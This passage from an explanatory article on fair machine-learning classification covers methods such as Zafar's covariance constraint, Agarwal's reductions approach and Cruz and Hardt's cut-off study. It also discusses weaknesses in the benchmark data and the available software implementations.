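The method for training classifiers that satisfy preferred impact or preferred treatment fits separate weights for each group and replaces the number of acceptances with the sum of max(0, θᵀx). For preferred impact, each group's sum must be at least as large as under the equal-rates classifier. For preferred treatment, each group's sum under its own weights must be at least as large as under the other group's weights. Both optimization problems are convex-concave, and this sum gives extreme scores too much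 weight, so the method has the same weaknesses as the constraint on error rates.

In a simulation with 20,000 people, separate classifiers trained without fairness constraints had an accuracy of 0.87 and accepted 16% of group 0 and 85% of group 1. They narrowly failed preferred treatment because group 1's classifier would have accepted 20% of group 0. Correcting this left the accuracy at 0.87. A single classifier trained with the covariance constraint for equal acceptance rates had an accuracy of 0.57, while a single classifier that satisfied preferred impact relative to that one had an accuracy of 0.76.

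In tests on COMPAS, the Adult census data and police stops, preferred treatment was about as accurate as no constraint. Preferred impact was more accurate than equal acceptance rates on all three datasets, with the largest gain on police stops. Requiring both standards at once was slightly less accurate than equal acceptance rates on the Adult data, perhaps because each group's classifier had fewer people to learn from.

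Accuracy improves partly because the standards are easy to meet. Any single classifier used for everyone satisfies preferred treatment automatically, since no group could prefer another group's classifier. COMPAS would pass because it does not use race, so ProPublica's complaint would not count against it under this standard. Preferred impact is harder to satisfy, but how hard depends on which equal-rates classifier is the baseline. If that classifier accepts very few people, almost any other classifier is an improvement. If a bank can make only a fixed number of loans and the equal-rates classifier already uses them all, one group can gain only at the other's expense, so preferred impact requires equal rates.

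The standards also apply only to groups. A woman may do better under the men's classifier even if women as a whole do better under their own. For this reason, Zafar and colleagues leave individual preferences to later work, and *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) describes their notion as fundamentally different from true envy-freeness. A higher acceptance rate may not benefit the group, because borrowers who default also suffer. Separate classifiers, like separate cut-offs, also require knowing each person's sex or race when making a decision.

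## Which methods came after, and how do they compare?

Some later methods kept the limit on average scores but changed which people it covers, while others replaced it with a limit closer to the classifier's actual decisions. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found that no other method they tested beat the simplest remedy, which is to train the most accurate model available and give each group its own cut-off. They did not test the covariance constraint, and the remedy doesn't work for decision-makers who cannot use each person's group membership.

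### Linear constraints on people with a positive label

In 2018, Michele Donini and co-authors published the method most similar to the covariance constraint. It aims for equal opportunity by requiring that the two groups' average scores differ by at most ε among people with a positive label, such as borrowers who repaid.

For a linear model, Donini's condition is again a linear condition on the weights. In the earlier example with four loan applicants, zero covariance meant that a year at the same address had to count twice as much as $10,000 in savings. If only B and D repaid, Donini's condition with ε = 0 compares just those two. They have lived at their addresses equally long but differ in savings, so the score has to ignore savings.

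Zafar et al.'s constraint on false negatives counts only mistakes, which makes the training problem non-convex. Donini et al.'s constraint counts everyone who repaid, including those the classifier accepts, which makes the problem convex again but approximates the error rate less closely. Their constraint also drops the factor p(1 − p), so a given ε allows the same difference in average scores regardless of group size.

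With ε = 0, a bank can impose the condition before training. It picks one feature on which the two groups of repayers differ, subtracts a multiple of it from each of the other features so that the groups' averages match, and then drops the feature it picked. Any linear classifier trained on the new features satisfies the condition. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) sets out a more general framework, which also handles numerical outcomes and sensitive attributes by dividing them into ranges.

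### How hard is it to equalise error rates?

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, studied what any method for equalized odds could achieve. They first showed that correcting a classifier after training can produce a much less accurate result than necessary. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and a borrower's group predicts repayment with 95% accuracy, while one other feature predicts it with 90% accuracy. A classifier trained only to avoid mistakes will use the group and ignore the feature. Its decisions then depend only on group, so correcting them to equalize error rates leaves it no better than a coin toss. A classifier that used only the feature would be right 90% of the time, with equal error rates.

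The correction fails here because the first classifier discarded useful information. Applying the correction to an accurate estimate of each person's probability of repaying avoids this. But Woodworth and colleagues show that the problem can return if training restricts the number or size of the weights.

Constrained training has a different weakness. The more flexible the classifier, the larger the gap in error rates can be among new people, even if the gap in the training data is small. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend training with the constraint and then adjusting the decisions for each group. A bank would use half of its data for each step. The remaining gap then depends on how many records the bank has for the rarest combination of group and outcome, rather than on how flexible the classifier is.

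The first of these steps is too hard to compute. Woodworth and colleagues prove, assuming that a certain problem in logic is hard, that finding a classifier that comes close to equalized odds and does nearly as well as the best fair linear one takes exponential time in the worst case. Under that assumption, no fast method, including the convex-concave procedure used by Zafar and colleagues, can be guaranteed to find such a classifier for every dataset.

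They therefore relaxed the requirement to one they call equalized correlations. If R is the score, it requires

Cov(R, z) × Var(y) = Cov(R, y) × Cov(y, z).

The score may be related to the group only to the extent that the label accounts for it. For a linear model this is one linear constraint, so the problem is convex. If the features, group and label are jointly Gaussian, the constraint is equivalent to equalized odds for linear predictors. With binary labels it is weaker, because it only requires a weighted average of two gaps in mean score between men and women to be zero, one among people who repay and one among people who default. Higher scores for men among people who repay can therefore cancel higher scores for women among people who default.

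### Reductions to weighted problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to constrain the decisions themselves while using ordinary training software. They change the weights and labels of the training examples, retrain, check the acceptance rates and repeat. For equal acceptance rates, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
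2. Compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. Add a charge for accepting members of the group with the higher rate, and a discount for the other group.
3. Turn the charges into weights and labels, and train a new classifier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, adjusting the charges each time. The final classifier is a lottery over all the classifiers trained so far.
5. Stop when neither a different classifier nor different charges would change the total of errors and charges by more than a small amount, ν.

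Suppose a bank's records contain equal numbers of men and women, and the bank has reached a penalty of 0.2 for accepting a man. The penalty for a wrong decision is 1.

| Past borrower | Cost of refusing | Cost of accepting | Label used in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who repaid | 1 | 0.2 | Accept | 0.8 |
| Man who defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Woman who repaid | 1 | −0.2 | Accept | 1.2 |
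| Woman who defaulted | 0 | 0.8 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The label is the decision with the smaller loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses. If the penalty rises above 1, some labels change. At 1.3, the man who repaid is labelled as someone to refuse, with a weight of 0.3. The method therefore resembles Kamiran and Calders's reweighing at low penalties and their massaging at high ones, except that it keeps checking the classifier's own decisions.

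This approach has several advantages over the covariance constraint. It works with any learning method that accepts weighted examples, including boosted decision trees, which are often more accurate than linear models. A few extreme scores cannot offset a disparity among everyone else, and shrinking the model's weights does not help satisfy the constraint. As with the covariance constraint, the bank needs the sensitive attribute only for training. For equalized odds, the penalties depend on the label as well as the group.

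Agarwal and colleagues prove that the lottery's error rate is close to the lowest possible under the constraint. The proof caps the total charge at a number B, and the gap can exceed the permitted level by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, plus sampling error. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, that is about 10 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. With B = 100 it is about one point, but the proof then allows for up to 2.6 billion rounds of training. Fairlearn, the Python library that grew out of this work, stops after 50 rounds by default. The proof also assumes that the software solves every weighted problem exactly, whereas logistic regression minimises a smooth loss instead. A bank therefore still has to measure the result, although the theory gives it good reason to try the method.

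The lottery is harder to defend to applicants, because two people with identical records can get different decisions, and so can one person who applies twice. Deza and colleagues examined a lottery from a later version of the method, which predicts quantities. Accurate but less fair models had high probabilities, and fair but inaccurate ones had low probabilities. The average across models was acceptable, but hardly any individual faced a model close to that average. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries many fixed penalties for unfairness and returns a single classifier. To equalise acceptance rates, it searches over one number with two groups and three with four groups. Equalized odds with four groups requires six. They consider the four-group searches too computationally demanding.

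The main version of the reductions method was tested on Adult, COMPAS, law student records and the Dutch census, with the sensitive attribute among the features. It matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and group-specific thresholds, within statistical uncertainty. The thresholds reduced the fairness gaps to about zero, but sometimes produced more errors than the reductions method did at a similar gap.

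### More measures and more groups

Reductions cannot equalise false discovery rates because the set of accepted people changes during training, which is also why Zafar and colleagues left these rates out. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), by Elisa Celis and co-authors, gets around this by fixing a range for the rate in advance. For example, "at most 12% of accepted applicants default" means the same as "false positives minus 0.12 times acceptances is at most zero", which contains no ratio. The algorithm tries a series of ranges, each time requiring every group's rate to fall within the range, and keeps the best result. It has guarantees for a large family of measures and allows overlapping sensitive attributes.

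Another extension covers combinations of attributes. Suppose black women, black men, white women and white men are equally numerous, and a bank accepts all the black women and white men and nobody else. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies separate constraints on sex and race. Zafar and colleagues suggested one constraint per combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes would require 1,024 constraints. Michael Kearns and co-authors (2018) instead added an auditor to the training procedure. In each round, the auditor searches for the worst-treated subgroup that a simple rule can describe, and the learner then adjusts. The auditor weights each violation by the size of the subgroup, so very small subgroups can still be treated badly.

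*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the reductions method to decisions with more than two outcomes.

### Penalties for neural networks

Most neural networks learn by taking small steps that reduce a loss, so unfairness can be added to the loss as a penalty, provided the penalty changes smoothly with the weights. In 2021 Kirtan Padh and co-authors replaced the abrupt step from refusal to acceptance with a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid that Yao and colleagues later studied. Their method can penalise several kinds of unfairness and several attributes at once. The fairret framework, by Maarten Buyl and co-authors, provides similar ready-made penalties for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and also covers measures with changing denominators.

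A second group of penalties uses a stronger form of covariance. Distance covariance is zero only if the score and the group are statistically independent. With two groups, it amounts to comparing the average distance between scores in different groups with the average distance within each group. In the earlier counterexample, the scores are 1, 1, 1, −3 in one group and −1, −1, −1, 3 in the other, and the ordinary covariance is zero. But two scores from different groups are 2.25 apart on average, and two drawn from the same group are only 1.5 apart, so the distance covariance is positive and the penalty detects the difference.

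*Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) uses distance covariance to learn new features that predict the label but not the group. In its simulations, the gap in acceptance rates was related closely enough to the distance covariance to justify using the covariance to control the gap. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) proves that, with enough data, the dependence on the group approaches the level, not necessarily zero, found at the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness for the chosen penalty. Khatti and colleagues object to penalties because tuning them is demanding and may never enforce the limit a user wants.

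Around 2020, Chen Zhao and co-authors applied the original decision boundary covariance to meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. They used the covariance as a fairness constraint on each task. Its simplicity helps, although a covariance estimated from so few people is bound to be unreliable.

### Stronger formulations of the exact problem

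In December 2024, Deza and colleagues published stronger formulations for the exact limit on the gap in acceptance rates. These use the loss to penalize solutions that mark everyone as half accepted. They treat a person marked as half accepted as an equal mixture of an accepted applicant and a refused one, whose scores average to the person's real score.

A borrower who repaid and has a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13. The lowest-loss mixture that treats this borrower as half accepted has scores of 4 and 0, with losses of 0.02 and 0.69. The average loss is 0.36, so the mixture adds 0.23. Equalising the rates only on paper therefore increases the loss, which favours weights that actually equalise them. The resulting problem is convex. It is exact if there is only one person, or if there is only one feature and a penalty for unfairness in one direction.

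Deza and colleagues show that the covariance constraint and the upper and lower surrogates of Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu correspond to the weak version of the problem, in which half acceptance carries no penalty. These older surrogates restrict the classifier only because users treat a constant that should be large as a setting to tune, and shrink it.

Solving the exact problem remains slow when fairness has to hold at many cut-offs. After up to an hour on simulated data with at most 100 people, the average gap between the best solution found and the theoretical limit was 4.9% with the new formulation and 36.6% with the standard one. For larger datasets, the paper recommends solving only the convex version, or starting from its solution and searching for improvements one weight at a time. The table compares the convex version's average training time with that of the reductions method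 for predicting quantities.

| Data | Records | Reductions | Strong convex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 1,994 | 191 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Law students, sample | 2,000 | 136 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Law students, all | 20,649 | 1,417 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Adult, sample | 2,000 | 103 seconds | 50 seconds |

On test data, the method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness was about as good as that of reductions, or better, and it produces a single model rather than a random choice among several. But the convex version stops getting fairer at some point, and only the slower search brings the disparity closer to zero.

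Deza and colleagues also compared their method with the older surrogates. On 200 simulated people, generated with a procedure from Zafar and colleagues, both surrogates led to weights close to zero, which are perfectly fair but give the bank no useful information. On a sample of 1,000 CelebA photographs, neither surrogate could reduce the gap in acceptance rates below a certain level, however large the penalty was.

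But when the exact method limited the gap at a single cut-off, many people's scores ended up almost exactly at the boundary. Tiny differences in their features then decided who was accepted, and the fairness did not carry over to new people. The older surrogates partly avoid this because they account for how far scores are from the boundary. Deza and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring similar acceptance rates at up to 15 cut-offs at once. With this change, their convex version reached lower gaps on test data than either surrogate. This result comes from one small sample of photographs, but it is consistent with the findings of Lohaus and colleagues on the same dataset.

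### Comparisons of existing methods

The results so far come from people testing their own methods. Sorelle Friedler and co-authors published an early comparison of existing methods in 2019. According to *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), they tested four approaches, including the covariance constraint, and examined how fairness measures relate to each other and how much the results depend on data preparation. Many of the measures were strongly correlated. The methods were fragile, since their fairness changed with how the researchers prepared the data or split it into training and test sets.

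Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, extended this to 18 variants of 13 approaches, again including those of Zafar and colleagues. They used three datasets, four measures of accuracy and five of fairness. Methods that adjust a finished classifier were the fastest and coped best with errors in the training data. Methods that change the data or the training often missed their fairness targets when the data contained errors. But according to Islam and colleagues, adjusting a finished classifier is so simple that it gives little control over the balance between accuracy and fairness.

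Cruz and Hardt removed that drawback by working out how to choose cut-offs that allow a gap in error rates of, for example, five percentage points instead of none. A linear program finds the false positive and true positive rates for each group that produce the fewest errors while keeping the differences between groups within the permitted gap. Allowing a small gap can also make the lottery unnecessary.

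Cruz and Hardt both had a stake in the comparison. Hardt had co-proposed group-specific cut-offs for equalized odds in 2016, and Cruz had led work on FairGBM, a fairness-constrained form of boosted trees and one of the methods tested. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to cut-offs in two ways. Researchers had compared cut-offs that equalise error rates exactly with methods that leave a gap, and had applied the cut-offs to a weaker underlying model than the one their own method produced. Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing" to correct the second problem. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 38 points, and a fairness method has an accuracy of 78% and a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing takes the second model's scores and chooses each group's cut-off for accuracy alone. If this raises its accuracy only to 80%, the ordinary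 model has the better scores, and the fairness method should be tested by adjusting the ordinary model's cut-offs until its gap is also 5 points and then comparing accuracy.

The main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, on subjects such as income, employment and health insurance. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and the sensitive attribute was race, with four groups. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either false positive or true positive rates.

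On every task, the researchers took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and varied its cut-offs. At every level of unfairness, this matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of error. The result was the same when the data included only black and white people, and on a separate dataset of medical expenses. Among the competing methods, reductions and FairGBM did best, though reductions took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. Methods that change the data before training did poorly.

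The most accurate underlying model was always a set of boosted trees, but on three of the five tasks it had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods sometimes find better scores because they use more computing power. Fairness methods may therefore still be useful, but the result shows that anything they contribute is in the scores, and the rest of the adjustment for fairness comes from the cut-offs.

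The finding conflicts with Woodworth and colleagues' warning that correcting a finished classifier can work very badly. Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases do not seem to arise in real tabular data, where boosted trees probably estimate each person's chance of the outcome nearly as well as possible. They did not test images or text.

Cruz and Hardt did not test the covariance constraint under that name, but they tested a very similar method, the correlation remover. It subtracts from every feature the part that a linear formula can predict from race. Any linear score built from the remaining features has zero covariance with race, so logistic regression on those features is the same as the covariance constraint at c = 0 with race as an input, apart from any penalty on large weights. On the two tasks shown in most detail, no model based on logistic regression came close to the best combinations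 of accuracy and fairness, partly because linear models were less accurate to begin with and partly because the experiment measured error rates, which this constraint does not target.

A bank that may not use race when deciding will learn little from this comparison about which group-blind method to choose.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Recent benchmarks have mostly turned to other questions. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) studies large networks that are trained on many tables so that they can make predictions about new ones. It averages accuracy and fairness over 120 tasks from the same American survey. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) examines at which stage to correct for bias when the training data are artificial records designed to protect privacy. It uses the methods in AIF360, a fairness toolkit started by IBM, which do not include the covariance constraint. *LLMs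 Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares eight established methods with language models and does not find that language models make the older methods obsolete.

None of this changes the ranking from 2023. An accurate model with group-specific cut-offs is the best starting point for ordinary tabular data when the decision-maker may use group membership. When group membership can't be used in decisions, reductions seem strongest among the widely available methods, because they work with more accurate models than the covariance constraint and check actual decisions. This judgment rests more on their design than on a large head-to-head test without access to group membership.

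### Problems with the test data

Much of the evidence about all these methods comes from a few old datasets. One of them, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census, and CRAN's *Fairness Auditing and Debiasing for 'mlr3'* warns of its age, limited documentation and outdated coding of features. The task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the choice of threshold strongly affects the results. Only 11% of the women in the data earned more than that, so a classifier can be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A lower threshold would change both the gap between the sexes and the accuracy lost by closing it. The task also doesn't correspond to a decision that anyone makes.

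Cruz and Hardt rejected the popular COMPAS dataset because its measurements are biased and some of its features reveal the outcome to be predicted. They also rejected the popular German credit data, which Zafar and colleagues used in 2015, because it has only 1,000 records from 1973–75 and its coding makes it impossible to recover people's sex reliably. Their replacement for Adult has 1.6 million records, compared with Adult's 49,000.

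How researchers prepare a dataset can matter as much as which dataset they use. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) compared models on differently prepared versions of the same data. Rankings by predictive performance agreed well across versions, with an average correlation of 0.747, but rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of 0.04, so the fairest model under one preparation could be among the least fair under another. Repeating Friedler's comparison on versions of the Bank data showed the same instability. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that change how a model is trained, prepares and splits the data the same way for every method.

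This should lower confidence in small differences between methods, including many that Zafar and colleagues reported. The agreement across five large tasks in Cruz and Hardt's study is more convincing.

Better collections of datasets now exist, such as FairGround, which brings together 44. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) used 36 of them, leaving out six because of their size and two, including the police stop data, because they were no longer available for download. Even so, Adult is still one of the four datasets in *Where to Intervene?*.

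### Software and use

The covariance constraint is easiest to find in R, where the fairml and mlr3fairness packages both offer it. The mlr3fairness version, which pfistfl documents in *Classification Fair Logistic Regression With Covariance Constraints Learner*, calls fairml and sets the unfairness limit to 0.05 by default. Since fairml limits the correlation, this limit is not the threshold c from the original papers.

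The original Python code is still public under an open-source licence. According to *Fairness in Classification*, it covers acceptance rates, error rates and the later preference-based standards. The package fairensics adapts part of this code. Another package, scikit-lego, a collection of add-ons for the machine learning library scikit-learn, has offered a logistic regression with a covariance threshold. It has also offered a version that applies the threshold only to people with a positive label, much as Donini's method does.

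The two best-known fairness toolkits use other methods. AIF360 includes those of Kamishima, Celis and Kearns, and Fairlearn is built around reductions and group-specific cut-offs. In March 2022, GitHub contributor rensoostenbach (2022) submitted code to add the covariance constraint to Fairlearn, but it does not seem to have become part of the library. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) explains that, with reductions, the underlying learning method needs no information about fairness or the sensitive attribute. Reductions are therefore easier to support, because one implementation works with many kinds of model.

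It is harder to tell who uses these methods. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects and found that 20.7% of those correcting for bias used "fairness constraints", which had overtaken adjustments to finished predictions around 2021. That figure does not count the covariance constraint separately, and many GitHub projects are exercises or research code. The papers and benchmarks on the covariance constraint do not describe any bank, employer or court using it for real decisions.
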